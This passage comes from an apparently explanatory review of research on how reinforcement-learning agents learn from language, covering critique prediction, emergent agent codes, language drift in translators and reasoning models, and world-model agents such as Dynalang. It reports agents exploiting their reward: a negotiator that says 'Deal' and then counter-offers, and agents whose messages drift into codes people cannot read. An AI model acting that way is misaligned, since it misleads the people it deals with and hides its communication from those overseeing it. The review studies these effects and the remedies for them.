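where $J$ is the expected reward and $\lambda$ sets how much the forecast of the critique counts. In the test the model gets one attempt and no critique. On logic puzzles about who lies and who tells the truth, it solved 6% before training, 37% after training on reward alone, and 88% with the prediction objective. On competition mathematics the gain over reward alone was smaller, from 53% to 57% with one training set and from 56% to 64% with another.

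Some of the improvement may come from having a stronger model as a critic, but a model that received the same kind of critiques during training, and used them to revise its answers for reward, solved only 35% of the puzzles on its first attempt. It had learned to use a critique when one was available. Song and colleagues argue that a critique, unlike a reward, provides something to learn from every failure. In a maze task, the model trained with reward alone got stuck answering "infeasible" for every maze. Their mathematical analysis partly supports this argument. It shows that, under simplifying assumptions, predicting critiques changes parts of the network that reward barely affects early in training, but it does not prove that those changes increase reward.

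In one test of transfer, they trained models only on writing stories, then scored them out of 10 on a benchmark that includes other kinds of writing. The model scored 5.71 before training and 5.92 after training with reward alone. It scored 6.29 when it was rewarded for revising with critiques, and 6.39 when it was trained to predict the critiques. The critiques helped on unfamiliar tasks, but predicting them added little more.

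Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, use predictions during the conversation as well. Before showing the user a response, their assistant drafts it, predicts the user's reply, and revises the draft if it expects a complaint. The complete system solved 79.6% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 74.1% for ordinary reward training. To measure what prediction contributed, they removed only the training on users' replies and kept the reward, the prompt and the revision step. Including that training improved task scores in every comparison and reduced the number of replies users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. Another language model played the users, so the assistant may have learned that model's habits rather than people's.

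*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports much wider transfer, which did not require the model to predict the teacher's replies. The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. One version had a single attempt at each problem. The other could try again after each mistake, with comments from a teacher who could see the solution. The researchers then tested both versions without a teacher on ten other tasks, including mazes, word games and poker. The model's average score was 46.9 before training, 46.5 after training with single attempts and 51.7 after training with the teacher. Training with the teacher raised its score on mazes from 75 to 87.5 but lowered its score on code editing from 21.3 to 18.7.

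Both versions rewarded correct mathematics, so the reward can't explain why only one carried over. The difference was that only one training environment included a teacher. In a separate experiment, Klissarov and colleagues also trained the model to predict the teacher's comments. The model could then criticise and correct its own answers, and it did better this way than with the real teacher's help.

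Real users' replies are harder to learn from than a teacher's. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a Meta study co-written by Weston, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the user messages in more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% were new attempts at a request that included some feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, so a model that imitated only praised answers would have very few examples. Jin and colleagues instead have a model rewrite its answer in response to the user's complaint, then train it to prefer the new version. When simulated users pointed out faulty steps in mathematics, this method raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8.

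*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on users' replies without the rewriting step. Suppose a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method shows the model the complaint and measures how the probability of each word in the original answer changes. Training then makes the model less likely to use the words whose probability fell. After training on 14,000 real conversations, a model with 8 billion parameters improved slightly on all five general benchmarks, for example from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, which compares responses to everyday requests. A smaller model gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 point on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

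These two methods learn from the user's reply without predicting it, and they depend on the user being right. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on such feedback improved results on MTBench but not on a harder benchmark. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, since the method cannot distinguish sincere corrections from manipulative ones.

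## Agents rewarded for communicating that stop using ordinary language

In the experiments so far, people or their scripts supplied the words, and the agent had to interpret them. Researchers have also trained agents to write messages to each other. Usually, one agent knows something that another needs, and both are rewarded only if they complete a joint task, however the messages are worded. Agents that start without a language invent codes that earn the reward but may fail in new situations. Agents that already know English can lose it during this training.

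### A game with invented symbols

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested two agents that started with no language. The answerer sees an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles (such as dotted or solid), which makes 64 possible objects. The questioner cannot see the object but has to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and only the questioner knows which two. The questioner sends one symbol, which has no meaning at first, the answerer replies with another such symbol, and they repeat this once. Both agents then receive a reward of 1 if the questioner gets both attributes right and −10 if it does not.

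The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, which combined familiar attributes in new ways. They ran three versions of the game, which differed in the number of symbols and in whether the answerer could remember the first exchange.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer has memory | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
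| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

A questioner that guessed would get both attributes right about 6% of the time.

With 64 symbols, the answerer could send 64 × 64 = 4,096 different pairs of replies. It mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own codes. A filled red triangle, for instance, was "14, 31" or "40, 1". Such a codebook is little help with objects it doesn't include.

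When the answerer had 12 symbols and the questioner had three, the questioner used its first question to indicate which two attributes the answerer should report. The answerer then had 144 possible pairs of symbols for the 16 combinations of values those attributes could take. It gave each combination a pair in which the second symbol had no meaning without the first.

The last version allowed only 16 pairs of replies, one for each combination. The answerer also had no memory, so it had to base each reply on only the object and the current question. These limits leave almost no room for an arbitrary code. If the agents use the same question when the task is colour and shape as when it is colour and style, the reply can only be about colour, because there are no spare replies for anything else. The agents settled on one question for each attribute and a consistent set of four answers to it.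 Most of the remaining mistakes were wrong answers to the right questions.

This experiment measured transfer, although on only about 13 new objects. Reward and training success were the same in all three versions. The limits on vocabulary and memory determined whether the agents developed a narrow code or a fairly general one. Even the general code was not ordinary language, since a person would need a key to read it.

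### Negotiators and translators that began with human language

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided some books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a network to imitate these conversations, then rewarded it for its own score as it negotiated with a copy of itself.

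When both copies kept learning, their messages moved away from human language. Lewis and colleagues mention this only briefly and give no measurements. To prevent it, they froze one copy and added an update on the human conversations after every four reward updates. The agent kept writing understandable English, but its improvement against the frozen copy did not carry over to people. Its average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 against the frozen copy and fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people. It reached a deal with people 67% of the time, down from 77% before reward training. Agents that pursued their score tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked better on the frozen copy than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing.

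One version of the agent also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation. It sometimes opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. The researchers suggest it had picked up a pattern from the human conversations, where these phrases usually come near the end and the other person rarely keeps bargaining after them. The phrases were still English, but the agent used them to get its offer accepted rather than to express agreement.

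Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured language drift, the loss of ordinary language, more directly in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. They connected two translation programs. The first turned a French image caption into English, and the second turned that English into German. Both had already learned from human translations. In further training, the first program's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the second gave to the correct German caption. The second learned, through ordinary supervised training, to produce the correct German from whatever message it received.

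Each caption also had a human English translation, so the researchers could check the intermediate English message against it. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. One English message contained "table" six times in a row, yet the German produced from it was a good description of an old man looking at a table. In one run, the programs used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 captions whose human translation contained "child".

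Most of the improvement in German did not require drift. When the researchers trained only the second program, the German score reached 22.37. Letting the English change added about 2 points.

Lee and colleagues measured drift and success on new captions of the same kind. They did not pair the drifted French-English program with a different English-German one, which would have tested transfer to a new partner.

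### What the reward leaves open

A reward for joint success constrains what a message achieves and leaves its ordinary meaning free. Suppose a speaker $S$ and a listener $L$ earn an expected reward of $J(S,L)$. Now let $\sigma$ be any rule that swaps words one for one, such as "punk" for "child" and the reverse. If the speaker applies the rule to its messages and the listener undoes it, then

$$J(\sigma\circ S,\; L\circ\sigma^{-1})=J(S,L).$$

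English is therefore only one of an enormous number of codes that earn the same reward. Agents that were first trained on human text start out using language close to English, but the reward doesn't push them back if they drift away from it.

Some changes also increase the reward. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the first program used the most common words, such as "to" and "the", much less often, possibly because they do little to distinguish one caption from another. Once the other program had learned to work without these words, keeping them for the sake of grammar earned no extra reward.

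Freezing the listener, as Lewis and colleagues did, removes much of this freedom because the listener can't learn a new code. The speaker can still find phrases that work unusually well on that particular listener, such as the repeated demands.

### Ways to keep messages readable

Continued training on human text also pushes the agent toward ordinary wording. Lewis and colleagues' precautions limited the drift. Their agent's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86 (lower perplexity means the model gives those messages a higher probability). But they used the supervised updates and the frozen partner together, so their results do not show how much each contributed.

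Lee and colleagues tested two additions to the reward separately. One was the probability of the English message according to a language model trained on ordinary English. The other used the photograph that went with each caption. A network that matches images with text scored how well the English message fitted the photograph. With both additions, the first program's reward was

$$R=\log p(\text{German}\mid\text{message})+\beta_1\log p(\text{message})+\beta_2\log p(\text{image}\mid\text{message}),$$

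where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight of each addition. The table gives BLEU scores, using a language model trained on Wikipedia articles.

| Training | English message | German translation |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With image score | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With both | 23.65 | 27.87 |

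The language model helped much more than the images did on their own, but it measures only whether a message is plausible English. "Democracy is a political system" would score well even if the message was supposed to describe two elephants and a lion. The image score partly corrects this because it depends on what the message is about. Combining the two, with a language model trained on image captions, raised the English score to 26.24, close to where it started. These additions also improved the German, so keeping the messages readable did not hurt performance on the task in this case.

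Another remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from its original policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every message the same probability and grows as they differ. If $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_0$ the original and $m$ a message, the penalty equals

$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}[\log\pi_0(m)]+\beta H(\pi).$$

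The first term works like Lee and colleagues' language-model reward, with the original policy as the language model. The second term, the entropy $H(\pi)$, favours variety. With a French-English translator as the original policy, the first term would also depend on the French caption, so the penalty would discourage fluent sentences with the wrong meaning as well as garbled ones. Lee and colleagues did not try this penalty, which would also discourage useful changes.

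In *Infinite use of finite means*, Hazra, Dixit and Sen (2020) used intrinsic rewards for a different purpose, to get agents without a language to develop a systematic code. A speaker received an instruction such as "push a red circle" and sent symbols to a listener, which saw a small grid of objects and had to carry out the instruction. If the symbols were ambiguous, the listener could learn to ignore them, and the speaker got no useful feedback.

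The first intrinsic reward was for messages that identify the instruction. A separate network tried to work out the instruction $c$ from the message $m$, and the reward rose with $\log q(c\mid m)$, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. The second was for messages that affect what the listener does. It compared the listener's probabilities for its next action $a$, given the grid $g$ and the actual message, with its average probabilities over other possible messages:

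$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(a\mid m,g)\,\|\,p(a\mid g)\big)\big].$$

A listener that ignores its messages makes this quantity zero.

Two tests measured transfer. In the first, the researchers told the agents to walk to a red square, which had never been their target in training. Success was 73.4% without the intrinsic rewards and 80.2% with them. In the second, agents that had learned "push", "push twice" and "pull" had to "pull twice", and the intrinsic rewards raised success from 65.3% to 69.8%. Agents trained with only the intrinsic rewards developed a partly systematic code, but they did much worse at the tasks.

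The agents used one symbol for red and another for square, and combined them correctly for the red square. Neither intrinsic reward favours human words, because both stay the same if the agents consistently replace their symbols with others. The rewards can therefore encourage agents to use messages, but cannot keep those messages in English.

### Reasoning models that switch languages

A modern reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Much of its training uses verifiable rewards, which depend on an automatic check of the final answer. The model acts as both speaker and listener, because it writes the working and then uses it to produce the answer. A reward for the answer alone does not determine which language the working should be in.

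In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems in Ukrainian. Its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its output fell from 83% to 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was English. The switch happened quite suddenly, between about steps 100 and 250 of training, and accuracy jumped at the same time.

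This model switched to a language in which it already reasoned better, unlike the translators that used "punk". During training it made several attempts at each problem, some of which happened to be in English. The English attempts succeeded more often, so the update made English more likely next time. The same model hardly switched on Chinese problems. Switching also increased with difficulty. A Qwen model trained on easy Korean problems kept 94% of its words in Korean, but adding harder problems reduced this to 14.5%.

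Park and colleagues tried several ways to keep the model writing in Ukrainian. Making its attempts less random kept about 80% of the words in Ukrainian, with an accuracy of 64% to 66%. Training on four languages together had a similar effect, but adding only Korean did not stop the model from switching languages. Rewarding the model for using Ukrainian also preserved the language but reduced the gain in accuracy. Making the attempts less random preserved more than half of that gain.

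The study mainly measured drift, but it also included a test outside mathematics, in which the Qwen model trained on the harder problems answered general-knowledge questions in Korean. Only 23% of its words were Korean, compared with 72% for the model trained only on easy problems. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 33.4% against 31.5%. The language switch carried over to a new subject, with at most a small improvement in the answers.

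Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, compared different rewards on the same mathematics problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. Their strict language reward gave −1 to any response that was not entirely in the question's language. They tried a further reward for reasoning that matched the model's own correct reasoning in English, as judged by another language model. The table shows averages over the five languages for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

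| Training | Entirely in the question's language | Correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 6.0% | 34.8% | 3.9% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| With strict language reward | 99.2% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| With match to English reasoning as well | 99.2% | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| The same after a second round | 99.5% | 42.7% | 42.5% |

The reward caused the drift here, because the accuracy-only version and the version with the language reward differed only in their rewards.

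A milder language reward failed on this model. It gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the right language. If the model succeeds with probability $p_E$ in English and $p_L$ in the language of the question, English pays better whenever

$$0.9\,p_E>0.9\,p_L+0.1,$$

which means whenever it raises accuracy by more than about 11 percentage points. For the small model, the gap between the accuracy-only and strict versions was 18 points, and the milder reward left it at 0%. A model with 7 billion parameters had smaller gaps in most languages, and the milder reward kept 76% of its responses in the right language. The exception was Korean, where the gap was largest and the figure was again 0%.

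Zhang and colleagues measured transfer to languages that were not in the training set. After accuracy-only training, the small model solved 54% of problems posed in Spanish, up from 40%, but it no longer answered any of them in Spanish. With the strict language reward and the match to English reasoning, it kept to the right language in 99% of Spanish and Vietnamese responses but only 33% of Arabic ones. Their training formula also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but their comparisons varied the rewards but not this penalty.

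### The cost of the repair, and a model that did not switch

In August 2026, Kirouane and Petrocheilos, in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, cited Zhang and colleagues' experiment as showing that an accuracy-only reward reduced language consistency to zero and that a consistency reward repaired it "at no accuracy cost". The original figures support the collapse and the repair, but they support the claim about accuracy only when the repaired model (35.6% correct) is compared with the model before reward training (34.8%). The repaired model was 14 points less accurate than the model trained on accuracy alone, and the model trained with the language reward but without the match to English reasoning was 18 points less accurate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek accepted a small loss of performance when it added a consistency reward in training its R1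 model.

Their own experiment had a different outcome. They first used examples to teach a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, which it then did on 98.0% of Greek questions. Next they rewarded it for correct answers, the requested format and finishing within the length limit. They did not reward it for using a particular language or penalize it for diverging from the original model. Afterwards, 98.2% of its reasoning was still in Greek. The reward training did have an effect, since the share of responses without the requested answer line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%.

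One likely reason is that English offered this model little advantage. In an earlier comparison that varied only the language of the reasoning, English improved accuracy by 1.4 points, well within the noise. The model also wrote almost all its reasoning on Greek questions in Greek, so training had few English attempts to reinforce. Presenting the problems in Greek and English pairs may also have helped, as may training only a small add-on to the model.

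The experiment measured drift but gives no clear evidence of transfer. Accuracy on the Greek tests rose by 3.5 points, but in an earlier experiment, changing only the random seed had shifted the score by 7.7 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran each version once, on one model, and say their result contradicts the earlier findings only under these conditions.

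## An agent that uses hints and manuals to predict what it will see

Most of the agents described so far received commands or questions and earned rewards for responding correctly. People also use language to describe where things are, how they work and what has already happened. Lin and colleagues built Dynalang, an agent that uses such descriptions to predict what it will see and read and which rewards it will get. It outperformed agents that learned actions directly from reward, but mostly on the tasks it was practising. When other researchers tested Dynalang on new games in 2025, it won almost none of them.

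### One remark, two right actions

Lin and colleagues suspected that language and the best action are often only weakly related, as with "I put the bowls away". In a simple case, a person tells a robot whether the bowls are in the cupboard or on the table. Each location is equally likely, and the robot is equally often clearing up or setting the table.

| The person says the bowls are | Best action when clearing up | Best action when setting the table | What the robot will see in the cupboard |
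|---|---|---|---|
| in the cupboard | leave them | move them | bowls |
| on the table | move them | leave them | no bowls |

For each sentence, the best action is to move the bowls in one task and leave them in the other, so the sentence alone carries no information about the best action. In either task, though, it provides one bit of information about what is in the cupboard.

A policy that is also given the task has all the information it needs to choose correctly, so the argument is about how hard the rule for choosing is to learn. By trial and error, the robot learns what the sentence means only from actions that happen to suit both the sentence and the task, but a robot that predicts what it will see can test a prediction each time it looks in the cupboard. Commands work the same way, since the robot can use "get the bottle" to predict that picking up the bottle will earn a reward.

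### Learning to predict, then practising in imagination

Dynalang extends DreamerV3, an existing algorithm that trains a world model and a policy together. It works as follows.

1. At each time step $t$, the agent receives one image $x_t$ and one word token $l_t$. A sentence of seven tokens takes seven steps to arrive, and the agent can keep moving in the meantime. When nobody is speaking, the token is blank.
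2. An encoder compresses the image, the token and the agent's memory $h_t$ into a short code $z_t$, called the latent state.
3. A sequence model takes the latent state, the memory and the agent's action, updates the memory, and predicts the next latent state.
4. A decoder tries to reconstruct the image and the token from the latent state and the memory. It also estimates the reward and whether the episode will continue. Training reduces the errors in all four.
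5. The policy practises on sequences of 15 steps that the world model imagines.

The loss for the prediction in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=0.5\,\max\big(1,\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,\mathrm{sg}(z_t)\,\|\,\hat z_t\,]\big),$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the prediction and $z_t$ is the code that the encoder produces once the new image and word arrive. Both are probability distributions, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that this loss changes the prediction to match the code and leaves the code alone. The maximum means that training stops working on a prediction once the divergence falls below 1.

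Another loss, with a weight of 0.1, does the reverse and makes the codes easier to predict. Alone, this loss could lead the encoder to produce the same code for everything, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. The reconstruction losses prevent this, because the decoder cannot rebuild different images from identical codes.

Suppose the agent reads that the bottle is in the living room and sees it there 30 steps later. If the agent remembers what it read, its prediction is better and its loss is lower. Training therefore favours remembering the sentence and linking the word "bottle" to what a bottle looks like.

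The policy still learns from task reward. At each step of an imagined 15-step sequence, the policy picks an action and the world model predicts the next latent state and the reward. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would follow the sequence, and the policy learns from the total. All the imagined rewards are estimates of the task reward that the agent has received in the real environment.

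### Hints in a simulated home

Lin and colleagues created HomeGrid, a home with three rooms laid out on a grid, to test different kinds of language. The agent sees only the nine squares around it. The 38 tasks include finding the plates, moving the fruit to the kitchen and opening the recycling bin. Each completed task earns a reward of 1 and brings a new task, until the episode ends after 100 steps. Objects move during the episode. Each bin opens in only one of three ways, and the correct way changes between episodes. Trying a wrong one jams the bin, sometimes permanently.

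All agents received the tasks in words. In separate experiments they also received one of three kinds of hint:

- where an object is or will be, such as "the plates are in the kitchen";
- how a bin works, such as that a pedal opens the recycling bin;
- the correction "no, turn around" when the agent had moved further from its target.

An agent could do without any of these by exploring, so the hints only saved time.

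After 50 million steps, Dynalang scored higher with each kind of hint than with the task alone. R2D2, an agent that learned a policy directly from reward, learned to use the task instructions and the corrections, but its score fell as the language became more varied. This fits the example of the bowls, since "no, turn around" almost names the right action, unlike "the plates are in the kitchen". A third agent, IMPALA, hardly learned the tasks.

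These results come from only two training runs per agent. The agents also differed greatly in size: Dynalang had 281 million parameters, R2D2 had 27 million and IMPALA had 10 million. Lin and colleagues enlarged R2D2 to 37 million parameters and IMPALA to 34 million, and found no improvement. Training R2D2 to reconstruct its current image and words did not help much either. These checks make size a less likely explanation, but in both of them R2D2 was still far smaller than Dynalang and was not trained to predict the future.

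A later experiment found that richer language can help an agent that learns actions directly. *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on recorded episodes from HomeGrid and three other environments. The network learned to predict the next action in each recording from the events so far, the reward still to come and a running commentary. The comments were about the last action ("You have gone to the wrong direction") or the next one. Averaged over the four environments, the agent scored 37.95% without comments, 47.81% with both kinds in fixed wording, and 57.95% when the language model GPT-4 reworded them in many different ways. Agents trained with both kinds of comment also adapted faster to a new task from 5 to 20 example episodes, which is a form of transfer.

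So varied wording need not harm direct action learning, but the two studies varied different kinds of language. Xi and colleagues produced the comments by comparing the agent's actions with an expert's, so many comments came close to stating the best action. Lin and colleagues' harder hints described the home and left the agent to work out what to do. Xi and colleagues' agent also learned from recordings, so it didn't have to search for rare rewards.

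### Following directions and answering questions

Commands should be the easiest kind of language for an agent that learns actions directly. Lin and colleagues tested Dynalang on commands in photorealistic scans of real homes. The agent had 10,819 written directions, such as "go past the bed to the door", and moved in steps of 25 centimetres. It received some reward for getting closer to the goal and a large reward for stopping in the right place. Dynalang followed significantly more of the directions than R2D2, which learns actions directly, but did worse than the best methods of the time, many of which learned from expert demonstrations or used networks designed for navigation. The researchers measured success during training, so the result is little evidence of how well Dynalang would follow new directions or navigate new homes.

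Dynalang can also produce language. In a simulated room with an object in each corner, the environment outputs a question about the colour of one object, waits, and then outputs the answer. The colours change after every question. To earn a reward of 1, the agent must look at the object and say the colour just as the environment outputs it. It loses 0.1 for a wrong colour and 0.01 for speaking at other times. With a vocabulary of 15 words, the agent learned to walk to the object and answer.

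With 10,000 words, most of them fillers, it learned nothing, probably because it almost never hit on the right word by chance. Lin and colleagues then added a penalty,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,\pi(\text{word the agent says})\,\|\,p(\text{word it expects to hear})\,\big],$$

which is small when the policy's choice of words resembles the world model's forecast of the next word. This brought performance back to the level reached with 15 words. As with Weston's teacher, the prediction objective had access to the right answers, because the environment stated them. The reward still had to teach the agent to go and look.

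### A game with a manual

Messenger is a game designed to test whether agents can use what they read in situations they have not practised. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021) introduced it in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The player has to collect a message from one character and take it to another without touching an enemy. The twelve possible characters, including a plane, a dog and a mage, appear on a grid as symbols without names. A manual explains which character is the enemy, which has the message and which is the goal. Its sentences come from 5,316 descriptions by hired writers, who might call the plane a "jet" or an "airliner". The roles change from game to game, so the same picture can require different actions.

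In stage 1, the characters stand still and the player only has to reach the right one. In stage 2, they may chase the player, flee or stay put. Stage 3 adds enemies that look exactly like the message carrier and the goal, so the player can tell them apart only by how they move. There are 44 training games and 32 test games. In the test games, a character that carries the message or serves as the goal never had that role in training.

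Hanjie and colleagues trained several networks by reward alone, usually starting each stage from what the network had learned in the previous one. The table shows how often two of these networks won training games and test games.

| Network | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π | 98%, then 2.5% | 94%, then 0.3% | 3%, then 2.6% |
| EMMA | 88%, then 85% | 95%, then 85% | 22%, then 10% |

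Random moves won 7.8%, 2.1% and 1.6% of training games in stages 1, 2 and 3. txt2π clearly overfit in the first two stages. It learned which roles the characters had in the training games, so it did worse than random play once the roles changed. In stage 3, it failed to learn even the training games.

EMMA received the same kind of reward in the same games and carried most of its skill over in the first two stages. The difference lies in how it reads. It uses attention, as Weston's memory network did, but separately for each character $e$:

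$$x_e=\sum_j \gamma_{ej}\,v_j,$$

where $v_j$ holds information from sentence $j$ of the manual, such as "enemy" or "goal". The weight $\gamma_{ej}$ is large when the sentence seems to be about that character. EMMA then puts $x_e$ on the grid in place of the character. The rest of the network sees an enemy in one square and the goal in another, and it can treat every enemy alike. EMMA did not start without language, though, because it read the manual through the pretrained model BERT.

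Hanjie and colleagues also tested how much an agent could learn just from which words and symbols occur together. In the training games, the mage, the orb and the sword always appear as a group, so an agent cannot tell from co-occurrence alone which symbol is the mage. A method that relied on co-occurrence won 22% of the stage 2 training games with such groups, while EMMA won 95%. EMMA could learn from what happened when it touched a character. If the manual says that the mage has the message, and touching a symbol earns the reward for collecting the message, that symbol must be the mage. Dynalang has access to the same evidence, because its world model also predicts rewards.

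Lin and colleagues gave Dynalang the manual one token at a time before each game. Dynalang learned faster and scored higher than EMMA, R2D2 and IMPALA, and it was the only agent to make real progress in stage 3. But the reported scores came from training, with two runs per agent. An agent can score high on Messenger's training games and still be almost unable to play new ones, as txt2π shows.

In stage 1, one version of the agent kept a world model for the images but sent the words straight to the policy. It did substantially worse than Dynalang, although both used the same base algorithm. This comparison isolates the role of prediction better than the one with R2D2, and it is good evidence that learning words through the world model made the training games easier. The way the words entered the model also mattered, since a version that read whole sentences at once did worse than Dynalang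 too.

Lin and colleagues then trained the world model on text alone, without images, actions or rewards, before it played stage 2. Dynalang normally used word representations from T5, a language model trained on large amounts of text, and did worse when it had to learn its own. Training on Messenger manuals closed much of this gap. Training on two million short children's stories written by GPT-4 led to better final scores than using T5. The stories are unrelated to the game, so this is transfer from general text to a new task, but the benefit appeared in how well the agent learned the training games, not in games it had never played.

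### New games

Earlier work by Zhong, Mu and colleagues, *Improving Policy Learning via Language Dynamics Distillation* (2022), gives some evidence that prediction helps agents in unfamiliar settings. They trained the same policy networks with and without a preparatory phase, in which each network learned to predict the next observation in recordings of skilled play, using the accompanying text. During the reward training that followed, a penalty kept the network's internal representations close to those it had learned from the recordings. The prepared networks did better in all five environments, four of which had separate test sets. In Messenger the network was EMMA, so prediction improved a design that already generalised fairly well.

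The most telling result came from a navigation task based on Google Street View, where the prepared network succeeded less often than its competitors on the training directions but more often on new ones. It therefore improved at transfer without having learned the training tasks better. Later performance dropped when Zhong and colleagues removed descriptions of the scene from the preparatory phase only, so the text mattered as well. In Messenger, however, networks that first learned to imitate the players in the recordings also did well, so some of the benefit there may come from seeing skilled play rather than from prediction.

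Prediction objectives can also let a model ignore the text. In *Language-Guided World Models*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained world models on 100,000 recorded games of a Messenger variant, with no policy involved. The mage never stood still in these recordings, so a model could predict its movements quite well without reading the manual's description of them. In the hardest test, each game had a new trio of characters, and every character had a new role, a new way of moving, or both. The researchers gave each model the manual and the opening position, had it simulate the rest of the game, and checked the rewards and penalties it predicted.

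| World model | Correct in the easiest test | Correct in the hardest test |
|---|---|---|
| No manual | 39% | 15% |
| Standard transformer | 68% | 50% |
| With EMMA's way of matching sentences to characters | 88% | 70% |
| With the meaning of each sentence supplied | 93% | 77% |

The standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, gave inconsistent results. With the same objective and recordings, some training runs did as well as the model with EMMA's matching, and others did no better than the model without a manual. Just as several policies can earn the same reward, several world models can fit the same recordings, and their predictions differ only when the characters behave in new ways.

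Zhang and colleagues also pointed out that Lin and colleagues' version of Messenger did not test generalisation. Nguyen and Lee (2025) tested Dynalang's generalisation in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*. They retrained Dynalang with its published code and settings, then had it play the test games. They also built an agent, LED-WM, from the same DreamerV3 algorithm as Dynalang. LED-WM's encoder matches sentences to characters much as EMMA does. It also calculates whether each character is moving towards or away from the player, which helps it match descriptions such as "the fleeing mage" to characters.

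The table compares win rates on test games. CRL, from *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* (2023), learns from reward without a world model. A constraint discourages it from linking characters to fixed roles.

| Agent | World model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynalang | Yes | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |
| LED-WM | Yes | 100% | 52% | 35% |
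| CRL | No | 88% | 76% | 32% |
| EMMA | No | 85% | 85% | 10% |

The figures for EMMA come from Hanjie and colleagues' test games. Nguyen and Lee's table instead lists EMMA's win rates on training games, which are 88%, 95% and 22% when it learns the stages in order.

Nguyen and Lee do not report how often their retrained Dynalang won training games, which makes its failure harder to interpret. In stage 1, it probably learned the training games but failed to transfer what it learned, since Lin and colleagues' agent had learned that stage well. In stages 2 and 3, it may also have failed to learn the training games, because Nguyen and Lee trained it from scratch on each stage, whereas Lin and colleagues had continued training it from the previous stage.

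Prediction showed no general advantage in this comparison. LED-WM did best in stage 1, clearly worse than both reward-trained agents in stage 2, and slightly better than CRL in stage 3. The gap between the two agents with world models was larger than the gap between LED-WM and CRL in any stage.

LED-WM's weak result in stage 2 is fairly clearly due to its narrow training games, which limited the agent even though it learned by prediction. Every training game in that stage has one character that chases, one that flees and one that stands still, while a test game may have three that chase. When the test kept the training combination of movements but changed the roles and the wording, LED-WM won 96.6% of games instead of 51.6%. In Zhang and colleagues' variant, where the training games include more combinations of movement, LED-WM averaged 1.16 points out of a possible 1.5 in the hardest test.

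LED-WM also predicts less than Dynalang. Nguyen and Lee found that training the model to reconstruct its observations made the policy generalise worse, so they removed the decoder for images and words. The model still predicts its next latent state, but it now learns that state mainly by forecasting rewards and the end of the game several steps ahead. Their finding is in tension with the idea that language carries over because the agent predicts everything it sees. They give no separate figures for removing the decoder, adding the matching step or changing how the agent samples its past games, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

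Finally, Nguyen and Lee tested whether the agent could prepare for a new game by imagining it. LED-WM read the manual, looked at the opening position and generated 60 imagined games. If the policy did poorly in them, it trained on more imagined games before playing. In stage 3 this raised its average score from −0.11 to −0.01, a gain no larger than the variation between training runs.

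## When reward alone was enough to teach language

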